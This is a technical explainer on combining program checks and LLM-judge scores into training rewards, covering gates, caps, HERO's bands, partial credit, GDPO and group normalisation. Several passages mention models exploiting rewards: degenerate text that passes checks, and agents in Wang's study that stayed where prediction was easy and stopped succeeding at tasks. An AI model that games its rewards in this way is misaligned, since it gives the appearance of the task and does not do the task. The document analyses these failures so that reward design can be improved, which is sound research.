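For the recall notice, w is 0.6 because the program items carry 6 of the 10 points. Weighting the items within each block gives a C of 1 for P, 0.5 for Q and 0.83 for R, and an M of 0.5, 1 and 1. An ordinary average with the same shares reproduces the original scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. The geometric mean gives 0.76, 0.66 and 0.90, which keeps the order but lowers the scores of P and Q, whose C and M differ most. The penalty grows with that difference. For example, a notice with perfect facts and a judge's score of 0.1 would get 0.64 from the ordinary average and 0.40 from the geometric mean.

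The geometric mean suits tasks where neither half is much use without the other. For example, a spreadsheet with correct totals is of little use if its summary is misleading. The geometric mean also makes the reward very sensitive to small changes in the judge's score when that score is low. If C is 1 and the judge's score rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the geometric mean rises by about 0.09, while the ordinary average rises by 0.025. Small inconsistencies in how the judge scores bad work can therefore have a large effect on training.

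### Gates and caps

A gate multiplies the weighted average by 1 if a required item passes and by 0 if it fails. With a gate on the refund total, Q falls from 0.70 to 0. The other two responses keep their scores, but Q's zero lowers the group's mean from 0.80 to 0.57. P's score had equaled the mean and is now well above it, so the update reinforces P, including its mediocre tone.

If all three program items are gates, R's reward also falls to 0, and only P, the worst-written notice, keeps a reward. R then gets the same reward as a notice with the wrong refund amount. A gate makes sense for a failure that makes the response useless, such as a wrong refund amount, but usually not for eleven extra words.

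In RLR3, the rubric labels each item as essential or additional. Yu and colleagues add up the weighted item scores, and then set the reward to 0 if either of these conditions holds:

- at least one essential item scores below 0.5, which counts as a failure
- at least two essential items score from 0.5 up to but not including 1, which counts as partly met

These thresholds apply after the item scores are rescaled within the response group. A second gate removes the reward when a response has faults that are not in the rubric, such as repetition loops and mixed languages.

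Under this rule, the reward depends heavily on which items are labeled essential. If only the date and the refund are essential, P keeps 0.80, Q gets 0 and R keeps 0.90. If tone is essential too, these rewards stay the same, because the rule allows P one partly met essential item. If clarity is also essential, P has two such items and drops to 0. A second half mark from the judge on an essential item therefore reduces the reward to 0, and a third or fourth has no further effect.

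Grading mistakes also add up under a gate. If a response meets three essential items but the grader wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of such responses get no reward.

A cap is milder. It leaves the score alone unless a required item fails, and then limits it to a maximum:

reward = the smaller of the weighted average and the cap

Zou and colleagues' scoring scripts cap an agent's score if it breaks a "red line". With a cap of 0.50 for a wrong refund, Q gets 0.50. A second notice with the wrong refund and a weighted average of 0.40 would stay at 0.40, so training could still favour Q's better writing. A gate would give both notices 0.

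The cap's level needs to be chosen with care, because a cap of 0.75 would leave Q's score of 0.70 unchanged. Even with a cap of 0.50, Q would score higher than a notice that states the right refund but fails every other item, which gets 0.30. The gate would reverse that ranking.

### Bands

HERO's rule for mathematics keeps right and wrong answers apart and still grades the responses within each group. A program first accepts or rejects each answer. Tao and colleagues then take the reward model's scores and stretch them separately among the accepted and the rejected responses:

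z = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest score in each set gets z = 0 and the highest gets z = 1. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Two settings, a and b, fix the width of the bands:

rejected: reward = −a + 2a × z

accepted: reward = (1 − b) + 2b × z

Rejected responses therefore score between −a and a, and accepted ones between 1 − b and 1 + b. Every rejected response scores below every accepted one if a + b < 1. The definition allows each setting to be as large as 1, so the ranges can overlap. With a = b = 0.6, they overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 on easily checked problems and 0.1 on mixed or hard-to-check ones, which leaves gaps of 0.9 and 0.8 between the ranges.

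For the recall notice, the refund check can replace the mathematical verdict, and the judge's mean score can replace the reward model's score. With both settings at 0.05, P and R are in the upper band. R has the higher judge score and gets 1.05, while P gets 0.95. Q is alone in the lower band, so its score counts as the lowest there and it gets −0.05. The stretching discards the size of the difference between P's and R's judge scores, so P would still have got 0.95 if its judge score had been 0.99 instead of 0.50.

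The program's mistakes still affect the reward. A correct answer that the program rejects can't get more than 0.05, however highly the reward model scores it. The reward model can still raise such an answer's reward to the top of the lower band, which matters most when the program rejects every response to a prompt.

An ablation suggests that most of the improvement comes from the lower band. Grading only the rejected responses, and giving all accepted ones the same reward, raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. Narrow bands worked best on the easily checked problems. On mixed problems, where the program rejects more responses, widths of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, but bands wider than 0.2 lowered the results slightly.

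### Blending without bands

Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the program's verdict and the reward model's score, with three different weights. The table compares these sums with each signal alone and with HERO. HERO normally also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and one row shows its results without this weighting.

| Reward | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
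|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Program only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Blend, program's weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Blend, program's weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Blend, program's weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The last column appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, because HERO's average over both hard-to-check benchmarks was 66.3. The first two rows use the matching figures from the main results.

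The best blend beats the program alone by only 0.4 points in each column, and the other two blends do worse than the program. Tao and colleagues conclude that naive blending makes the reward noisy and less closely tied to correctness. HERO beats the best blend by 3.3 points on the easily checked problems and 11.8 on the others. Without the prompt weighting, its lead falls to 2.1 and 8.0 points.

It is less clear that the bands themselves explain the rest. When a and b are equal, HERO's reward is also a weighted sum:

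reward = verdict + 2a × z − a

With a = 0.05, the verdict has a weight of 1 and the stretched score a weight of 0.1. These weights are very close to the 0.9 and 0.1 of the blend that did worst on the easily checked problems. If that blend had used scores between 0 and 1, it would also have kept every accepted response above every rejected one, because the reward model could have added at most 0.1.

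One possible explanation is that the blend used raw scores. Tao and colleagues tested thresholds from 1 to 7 on the same reward model, so its scores must spread over several points. In an equal blend of raw scores, any difference of more than one point would outweigh the verdict. The other explanation is that stretching the scores separately within each set matters more than the gap between the sets. Testing a blend with rescaled scores would help distinguish the two.

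### Partial credit or a full pass

Averages give credit for incomplete work, while gates and all-or-nothing verdicts do not. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for checklists in *Soft-SVeRL*, a paper from the AI company Cohere. Under strict passing, a response scores 1 if it meets every item and 0 otherwise, while under partial credit it scores the share of items it meets. They call the difference between the two scores the relaxation gap, which is 0 for a complete response and 0.8 for one that meets four items out of five.

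Partial credit helps most when full passes are rare. Suppose a model meets each of five required items 60% of the time, independently. Only 7.8% of its responses meet all five, and 52% of groups of eight responses contain no full pass. If only full passes earn reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. With three required items, that share falls to 14%, which is a reason to keep the list of required items short.

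Partial credit can also reduce noise. A single yes-or-no verdict on a whole response has a variance of up to 1/4. The average of K item verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K) if the judge's errors on different items are independent. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so the reduction is smaller.

Against this, partial credit rewards responses that have failed. Dash and colleagues work out when the benefit exceeds the harm, taking strict passing as the true goal. For a complete response, averaging is at least as good if the judge recognizes a satisfied item at least as often as it recognizes a complete response. For an incomplete response, averaging is at least as good if

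(f + (t − f) × m)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F

Here m is the share of items that the response meets, t is the rate at which the judge credits satisfied items, f is the rate at which it credits unsatisfied items, and F is the rate at which it passes incomplete responses when it gives a single verdict. The left side is the squared bias of the averaged score plus its largest possible variance. The right side is the mean squared error of the single verdict, which is off by 1 whenever the judge passes an incomplete response.

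Dash and colleagues estimated these rates for the open model GPT-OSS-20B as t = 0.873, f = 0.283 and F = 0.338. With these values and a checklist of five items, the condition holds only if m is at most 0.43, so averaging gives the more accurate signal for a response that meets one or two items. For a response that meets three or four, the bias alone is larger than the single verdict's total error, because partial credit departs furthest from the strict goal on near misses.

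This analysis probably overstates the harm in group-based training, because it counts an inflated score as an error even when every response in the group is inflated by the same amount. Subtracting the group's mean would cancel that inflation. Dash and colleagues also report that the bias was small enough in 81.5% of their samples. Strict passing isn't always the right goal either, since a recall notice that runs eleven words over the limit is still better than one that also leaves out the date.

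In their training runs with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, partial credit led to a score of 84.2 on IFEval, compared with 80.8 for a single verdict on the whole response. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict scored slightly higher, at 85.6 to 85.0. This fits the idea that averaging helps mainly when the judge is noisy. But the runs also differ in how many questions the judge answers about each response, so they don't isolate the effect of partial credit. A fairer test would compare partial credit with a reward that also has the judge grade every item but requires all of them to pass.

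The version of the method in which the model grades its own responses uses a compromise. A response that meets every item gets 1, and an incomplete one gets the share of items it meets multiplied by a scaling factor. With a factor of 0.5 and five items, each of the first four it meets adds 0.1 to the reward and the last adds 0.6. Incomplete responses that meet different numbers of items still get different rewards, so the model can learn from a group in which no response meets every item.

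### Ready-made components

Developers don't have to write these rules from scratch. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to the open-source library OpenEnv, describes components that they can combine:

- WeightedSum computes a weighted average and requires the weights to add up to 1.
- Gate returns 0 if a score is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise passes the score on unchanged.
- Sequential runs checks in order, returns 0 as soon as one of them does, and skips the rest.
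- LLMJudge sends the response to a language model and extracts a number from the reply.

A refund gate for the recall notice would be a Sequential with the refund check first and the weighted sum second. Q would fail the refund check, so the judge would not run on it. This saves money when many responses fail, but the developer gets no tone or clarity scores for the failed responses.

Inside a WeightedSum, a failed gate removes only its own share of the reward, so Q would keep its 0.70. One of the guide's examples puts a compilation check inside a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2. A program that fails this check loses 0.2 from its reward, whereas one that fails the gate in the guide's Sequential example gets a reward of 0.

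The guide's sample judge rates clarity from 0 to 10, but according to a comment in the code, the library then clamps the rating to the range from 0 to 1. If so, ratings of 1 and 10 both become full marks, and a developer who copies the example should rescale the rating first.

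## Normalising rewards across a group of responses

Whichever rule turns the item scores into one reward, training uses only the differences between rewards within a response group. A rubric weight therefore has an effect only as far as the responses differ on that item. For a weighted average, the analysis in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) splits a response's distance from the group's mean into one term per item:

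reward − group mean = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here d₁ is the response's score on item 1 minus the group's average score on item 1, and likewise for the other items. If every response passes an item, d is zero for all of them, so the item's weight has no effect.

### Four notices that pass every program check

Suppose a model writes four recall notices, A to D, that all meet the word limit, give the date and state the right refund. The judge gives all four full marks for tone and clarity, except D, which gets half marks for tone.

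| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program items, 6 points | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tone, 2 points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, 2 points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Advantage | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The program items hold 60% of the weight but contribute none of the signal in this group. D's advantage comes from losing a single half mark. If that was a judging error, a second scoring might take the half mark from A instead, giving A −1.73 and D +0.58.

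Giving the judge a smaller weight doesn't help here. When every response in the group gets the same score on the program items, the reward is a constant plus w times the judge's score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels w. D would still get −1.73 if tone had a weight of 0.02. It would also get −1.73 if its tone were perfect and its refund wrong, although that mistake lowers the reward by 0.3 instead of 0.1. The width of HERO's bands cancels in the same way whenever the program accepts every answer in a group and the trainer divides by the standard deviation.

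Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed how much harm this can do. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 10 points for success and a small bonus for predicting the next observation. A program checked the predictions, without a judge. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the remaining variation in reward. With bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about the same size, between 7 and 9, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1%. Wang's trainer pooled every step of every attempt, which allows larger values than a group of four. The agents had learned to stay where prediction was easy. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to the level of a run without the bonus.

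As the model improves, more groups tie on the program items. If the model states the right refund 95% of the time, all eight notices get it right in 66% of groups. When one of the eight gets it wrong, the refund scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the refund item's weight of 3 contributes about as much spread as a weight of 2 on a tone item that half of the notices pass. An item can lose influence without harm once the model has mastered it, but the judge's noise then dominates the differences in reward, which is a problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit for the noise in a prompt's update under the usual division. With the other terms fixed, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that limit.

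One way to handle tied items is to make them harder. When every response passes an item, *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose finer versions of it without seeing the responses. It keeps up to three that some responses pass and others fail, and splits the original item's weight among them. For the notices, "gives a clear reason for the recall" might lead to a finer item, such as "names the faulty part". This restores real differences between responses if the judge can grade the finer items reliably.

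### Normalising each reward before adding

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, changes the order of the arithmetic. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, compute the advantage in three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up.
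3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

Step 3 keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of the paper's runs failed to converge.

Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If the other earns both, they are (0, 2). The usual method gives −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. After step 2, GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 for (0, 1), since the tied reward contributes zero, and −1.41 and +1.41 for (0, 2). (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when they compute the standard deviation. Under the convention used for the recall notices, 0.71 would be 1 and 1.41 would be 2.)

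The paper also argues that GDPO can separate three responses that all have a total of 1, for example when two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. But under the paper's own formula, each response's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so they cancel and all three advantages are still zero.

After step 1, every reward that varies has a standard deviation of 1. The weights in step 2 therefore apply to rewards with equal spread, so their effect is closer to what the developer intended. A reward with a range of 6 no longer outweighs one with a range of 1 just because its range is larger.

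### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calls, mathematics and code. In the tool-calling runs, one reward from −3 to 3 measured whether the model called the right tool with the right inputs, and another scored the format as 0 or 1. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and another for keeping the response to at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages, and for mathematics it shows only AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks.

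| Task and model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, usual method | Accuracy, GDPO | Format or length met, usual method | Format or length met, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
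| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

On AIME, both methods made the models' responses shorter but reduced accuracy somewhat, and GDPO reduced it less. Across fifteen pairs of model and mathematics benchmark, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten, tied in one and had lower accuracy in four, and it produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. On code, with rewards for passing tests, length and running without errors, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's were shorter and had fewer bugs.

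Normalising the rewards separately did not make the weights fully reliable. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. It clearly rose only at 0.25. The models had learned the length limit within about 100 steps, long before they made progress on correctness, and they were still rewarded for this easy gain when the weight was smaller.

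A rule similar to a gate worked better. It gave a short response the length reward only if the answer was also correct. With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME with the 7B model rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The usual method gained less accuracy, reaching 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong.

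Other researchers have found smaller gains. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of the usual method at three sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Their own method did better than both on average at every size. It changes only the divisor of the weighted sum, so that a reward with a wide range can't dominate the divisor. All the responses in a group share this divisor, so changing it affects how strongly the group counts in the update but doesn't change the developer's weights.

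*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2 points from GDPO on questions about images. But the 7B model with the fullest preparatory training gained only 0.1 points on each of the two main benchmarks.

The clearest failure is in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs. Four variants of GDPO all did worse than a baseline that gave secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. *What Broke & Why* attributes this to the correctness signal being diluted across several channels. At least one of the four runs also ran out of memory, so this isn't a clean test. But the advice to make secondary rewards conditional on correctness, instead of normalising them alongside it, agrees with Liu and colleagues' own experiment on length.

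The main gap in this evidence for hybrid rewards is that programs computed every reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) comes closer because it trains an image generator on both a checklist score and a human-preference score. Training on either score alone made the other worse, and training on both with GDPO improved both. Neither study measures what happens when one score is mostly noise.

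### A judge whose marks barely differ

GDPO seems weakest here, judging by the arithmetic. Suppose two of four notices state the right refund, and the judge, which marks each notice from 0 to 1, finds all four almost equally well written. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Notice | Refund | Judge's mark | Advantage, usual method | Advantage, GDPO after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | +1.01 | +1.00 |
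| B | 1 | 0.79 | +0.99 | −0.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.81 | −0.99 | +0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

GDPO discourages B, which has the right refund, and encourages C, which has the wrong one, because the judge's marks for them differ by 0.02. The standard deviation of the judge's marks is only 0.007, and dividing by it turns a deviation of 0.01 into 1.41. Step 3 doesn't correct the signs, because every group already has a mean of zero and the whole batch is divided by the same number. Halving the judge's weight would correct them, giving B +0.29, because GDPO applies weights after dividing by the standard deviation.

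Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all responses get exactly the same score. A typical constant is one millionth, which is too small to matter when the standard deviation is 0.007.

A better safeguard is to ignore scores that vary too little. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also normalises each criterion separately, but only if the criterion has a measured reliability of at least 0.8 and a standard deviation above 5% of its possible range. Otherwise the criterion contributes nothing for that group, and its weight isn't redistributed to the others. The method limits each normalised score to between −5 and 5. In the table above, the judge's spread is 0.7% of its range, so training would use only the refund score.

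The spread threshold doesn't exclude marks from a judge that makes large random errors. If the judge marks equally good notices anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the marks vary enough to pass the threshold, and only the reliability requirement can exclude them.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Weng and colleagues take the opposite approach. They combine their rubric, code and overall scores first, subtract the group's mean, and multiply by a fixed number:

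advantage = 6 × (reward − group mean)

Their reason is that, when rewards are graded, the size of a gap shows how much the responses differ in quality. The usual division gives the same advantages to three nearly equal responses, with rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, as to a bad, a middling and a good response, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With the fixed multiplier, the nearly equal responses get −0.3, 0 and +0.3, while the bad, middling and good ones get −3, 0 and +3.

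For the four notices that passed every program check, D's half mark on tone now gives it an advantage of −0.45. A wrong refund in an otherwise perfect notice would give −1.35, three times as much, in proportion to the points lost. Noise in the judge's scores still affects the update, but in proportion to the judge's weight.

Weng and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without the division. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one without the division later improved faster, both in training reward and on IFEval, and reached a higher peak. Weng and colleagues call the run a diagnostic, and it used a cheaper judge than their main experiments. The results are smoothed curves for a single policy model, and the runs were not repeated, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

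The two versions also differ in the size of their updates. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.167, so groups with a wider spread get larger advantages than under the usual method, and groups with a narrower spread get smaller ones. Some of the faster progress could therefore come from larger steps on prompts where rewards vary widely. A fairer test would match the average size of the advantages in both versions.

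Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they dropped the division. In their tool-calling test with the 1.5B model, average accuracy barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of responses in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0%, averaged over five runs. The model had apparently learned the format through the same effect that ruined Wang's agents. When all four responses to a prompt earned the same correctness score, only the format separated them, and the division scaled that difference up to match the differences in other groups. Without the division, those groups likely had little influence on training compared with groups in which correctness differed by several points.

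The three components of Weng and colleagues' reward all lie between 0 and 1, so none counts six times as much as another just because of its scale. Anyone who drops the division needs to put the components on a common scale first.

### Which method suits which reward

Whether to divide by the standard deviation depends largely on what a small spread in rewards means. With a reliable pass-or-fail reward, one correct answer among eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33. Dividing by 0.33 roughly triples that answer's weight in the update, which is appropriate because the success is real and rare. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as adapting the step size to each prompt. In its tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was largest in the middle of training, especially on harder prompts. Noisy updates could reduce the benefit early on, and the gap between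 training with and without the division stopped widening late in training.

With a graded reward, a small spread more often means a near tie, so subtracting only the mean is safer. Most hybrid rewards behave this way once the model has learned the countable items. GDPO instead suits several dependable rewards that have different ranges and all still vary, such as test results combined with a length limit. A developer who includes a judge in GDPO should check that its scores are reliable and vary enough.

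*GOPO* (2026) instead replaces the rewards with evenly spaced ranks. This suits a judge that orders responses well but whose gaps between scores mean little, for instance because it bunches its scores near the top. Ranks also remove the influence of outliers. But they space a near tie as widely as a clear difference, so they amplify small random errors much as division does.

### How RLR3 spreads out bunched scores

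RLR3 normalises each item's scores across the group before adding the items up, using the lowest and highest scores instead of the standard deviation. Yu and colleagues designed this step for checks that return a degree of similarity. For example, two transcriptions of text in an image can both score above 0.9 even if one has a single wrong character and the other has ten, so the raw scores hardly help to rank them.

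The remapping uses a threshold, τ, and works as follows:

- The new scale starts at 0 if the group's lowest score is below τ, and at 0.5 otherwise.
- It ends at 1 if the group's highest score is above τ, and at 0.5 otherwise.
- The lowest score moves to the start of the scale, the highest moves to the end, and the others keep their relative positions.
- If all the scores are the same, they all become 1 when they are above τ and 0 when they are below it.

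Yu and colleagues don't give a value for τ, but 0.5 would match the rest of their scoring. With that value, similarities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become scores of 0.5, 0.78 and 1. The middle score is 0.78 because 0.95 is 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the way from the lowest similarity to the highest. The threshold prevents a group of uniformly poor responses from being rescaled to full marks.

When τ is 0.5, the remapping does not change pass-or-fail scores or the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. It affects only checks with finer scores, such as those for copied text and for boxes or points in an image.

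### When the remapped scores reach the gate

RLR3's gate is applied to the remapped scores. It requires every essential item to score at least 0.5 and allows at most one to score below 1. Suppose the task is to copy the shop's name and address from a photographed receipt. The table shows which of three responses keep a reward if only the name is essential, and which keep one if both items are essential and each response has the same similarity on both.

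| Similarity scores | After remapping | Keep a reward, one essential item | Keep a reward, two essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.5, 0.78, 1 | all three | only 0.99 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 1, 1, 1 | all three | all three |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.99 | 0, 0.34, 1 | only 0.99 | only 0.99 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0, 0.17, 0.5 | only 0.40 | none |

In the top row, the response with 0.90 on both items is the lowest in its group, so both scores become 0.5. The gate treats these as two partly met essential items and sets the reward to zero. The response with 0.95 also gets zero, because its remapped score of 0.78 is below 1. The remapping was meant to separate these two transcriptions, but the gate gives them the same reward. In the second row, the response with 0.90 on both items gets full marks because the others are no better.

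The gate also contributes to the problem. If it used the original scores, it would cancel all three rewards in the top row, since even 0.99 is below 1. The remapping lets the best response keep its reward, but it makes meeting a fixed requirement depend on the other responses in the group. The third row shows that this can happen with a single essential item. A similarity of 0.60 is above the threshold, but one excellent response in the group lowers it to 0.34, which the gate counts as a failure. In the last row, the remapping raises a failing 0.40 to 0.5, which counts as partly met.

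Yu and colleagues test RLR3 as a whole against ordinary verifiable rewards, so their benchmark gains don't show whether the remapping helps or how often it makes a response fail the gate. A developer could avoid these failures and keep the remapping's benefit by applying the gate to the original scores, with a fixed pass mark such as 0.85 for copied text, and using the remapped scores only in the weighted sum. All three responses in the top row would then pass, and their rewards would still differ.

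## Finding and repairing contradictions between graders

A program and a judge can give a response very different scores without contradicting each other. Notice P, for example, passes every program item but gets half marks from the judge, because accurate figures and a good tone are separate requirements. A contradiction arises when two results concern the same requirement and can't both be right, or when the rubric contains requirements that a response can't fully meet at the same time.

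Raw counts of disagreement mix these situations. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades AI customer-service agents in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Fixed rules check the order of the agent's steps and its permissions, and a judge checks what the agent tells the customer, such as a legally required notice. In 466 runs, the agent reached the right result but failed the check on procedure. The judge alone rejected 329 of these runs, the fixed rules alone 38, and both 99. The graders therefore disagreed in 79% of these runs, probably mostly because they were checking different requirements. To find real contradictions, a developer has to compare the graders item by item.

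### Two graders for one requirement

In RLCF, code never replaces the judge, so an item with a program gets two scores. Checklist items also overlap with each other. According to the prompts in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge must consider on every item whether the response contains excessive or off-topic information. The developers also add a general item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that covers the same problem.

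If a prompt sets a word limit, an overlong response can lose marks from the program and again from the judge, which may penalize it on the length item, the general item, and items unrelated to length. The judge is also instructed to ignore qualities that an item doesn't imply, which conflicts with penalizing length on unrelated items.

Weng and colleagues' framework has a similar overlap, because the judge's overall mark can penalise a fault that a checker has already counted. When the graders agree, the requirement gets more weight than the developer intended. When they disagree, for instance because the judge thinks a 118-word response exceeds a 120-word limit, the reward includes both a pass and a fail for the same requirement.

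### What averaging does to a conflict

RLCF handles a conflict on one item by averaging the program's score of 0 or 100 with the judge's score. A response that passes the program's check scores at least 50 on the item, and one that fails scores at most 50, so the judge can never lift a failed response above a passed one. It can only rank responses with the same program result, much as in HERO's bands but without the gap between them.

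This works well for a word count, where the program is nearly always right, but badly when the program passes nonsense, as it did with the jumbled Spanish translation. The published table has one figure per grader and doesn't link them to checklist items, so the calculation below assumes that the code tested whether the text was in Spanish and that the judge gave the same mark on both items. It leaves out the general item.

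| | Correct translation | Jumble |
|---|---|---|
| In Spanish, code | 100 | 100 |
| In Spanish, judge | 95.2 | 0 |
| In Spanish, average | 97.6 | 50 |
| Accurate translation, judge | 95.2 | 0 |
| Checklist score | 96.4 | 25 |

RLCF's developers write that the two graders "balance each other's shortcomings" here, and for this pair the graders do, since the correct translation easily beats the jumble. If the jumble were instead paired with a reply entirely in English, which the code rejects and the judge marks 0, the jumble would win by 25 to 0. Training would then favour the jumble if the pair passed RLCF's filter, which keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item.

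Averaging also hides the conflict from a developer who stores only the averages. An item score of 50 can mean that the program passed the response and the judge gave it 0, or that the program failed it and the judge gave it 100. On an item without code, it can mean that the response was mediocre.

### Conflicts that remain after adding code

Weng and colleagues average whole components instead of pairs of scores for one item, and they acknowledge that their reward does not explicitly resolve severe disagreement among its sources. When they repeatedly scored 16 fixed responses per prompt, adding code checks to the reward increased how often the top-ranked response passed every check, to 69.5% of runs. That measure uses the same checkers as the reward, so it can't show whether the checkers are right. If a faulty word counter fails a valid notice, including the counter in the reward lowers that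 notice's rank, and this counts as an improvement on the measure.

Even with code in the reward, the top-ranked response failed at least one check in 30.5% of the scoring runs. For some prompts, perhaps none of the 16 responses passed every check. In other cases, the judge's scores must have outweighed the code. When the overall mark has its full weight, code makes up a third of the reward. If a prompt has two checkers, failing one lowers the reward by 0.17, which a rubric score 0.5 higher would offset.

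### Literal and intended readings

A program applies an item exactly as its code defines it, while a judge may consider what the user wanted. Suppose the retailer prints each recall notice on a card that already has the retailer's address on it. A model writes a 112-word message and adds a 15-word address block. The program counts 127 words and fails the notice, but the judge decides that only the message counts toward the limit and passes it. The item doesn't say which words to count, so neither grader has made a mistake.

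Mehta and colleagues describe a request that would mislead any grader if taken literally. A user asks for help to "improve my Spanish" while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. A program that checked for ten translated words would pass such a list, while a judge given the whole prompt would probably mark it down. To avoid this, their rubric writers read several responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any items.

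The judge can also be the overly literal grader, as when it flagged "his heart" as alliteration. A developer therefore can't settle these conflicts by always trusting the same grader.

### Degenerate text that passes the checks

Mehta and colleagues point out that nonsense can pass an IFEval task if the only constraints are to avoid commas and the letter "c". The jumble that passed for Spanish is another example. The recall rubric has the same weakness. A notice that reads only "14 March. Total refund: 48.60 euros." passes all three program items and earns 6 of the 10 points, even if the judge gives it no points. A well-written notice that states the wrong refund and exceeds the limit also earns 6.

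The program's results are correct, since the text contains the right date and amount, but it is a mistake to count them towards the reward when the response is useless as a notice. A separate test can check whether the response is a coherent attempt at the task and override the other scores if it isn't. RLR3's second gate does this for repetition loops and mixed languages. The problem becomes more serious if the model learns to produce such text.

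### Items that pull against each other

A rubric can also produce a conflict when every item is scored correctly. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other gives one option in at most 12 words. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four items.

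If the items on travel options and cost are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the short answer wins by the same margin, so a rubric that allows both weightings doesn't determine which answer should win.

Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. For each item, let x be the first response's score minus the second's, and let w be the item's weight. The overall difference is

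difference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The first response wins if the difference is positive under every weighting the rubric allows, and the second wins if it is always negative. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

Notice R scores higher than Q whenever the refund has more weight than the word limit, and few retailers would dispute that it should. The choice between R and P is less clear, because P scores higher than R once the word limit's weight rises above 2. A retailer who knows only that this weight should be between 1 and 3 hasn't yet decided which of the two is better.

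Judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, only a list showing which response did better on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they explicitly ruled out majority voting. All six models gave the right answer for every pair with a clear winner and every pair of equals. But they also named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, depending on the model. In 577 cases a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and in all of them that response had won on more criteria.

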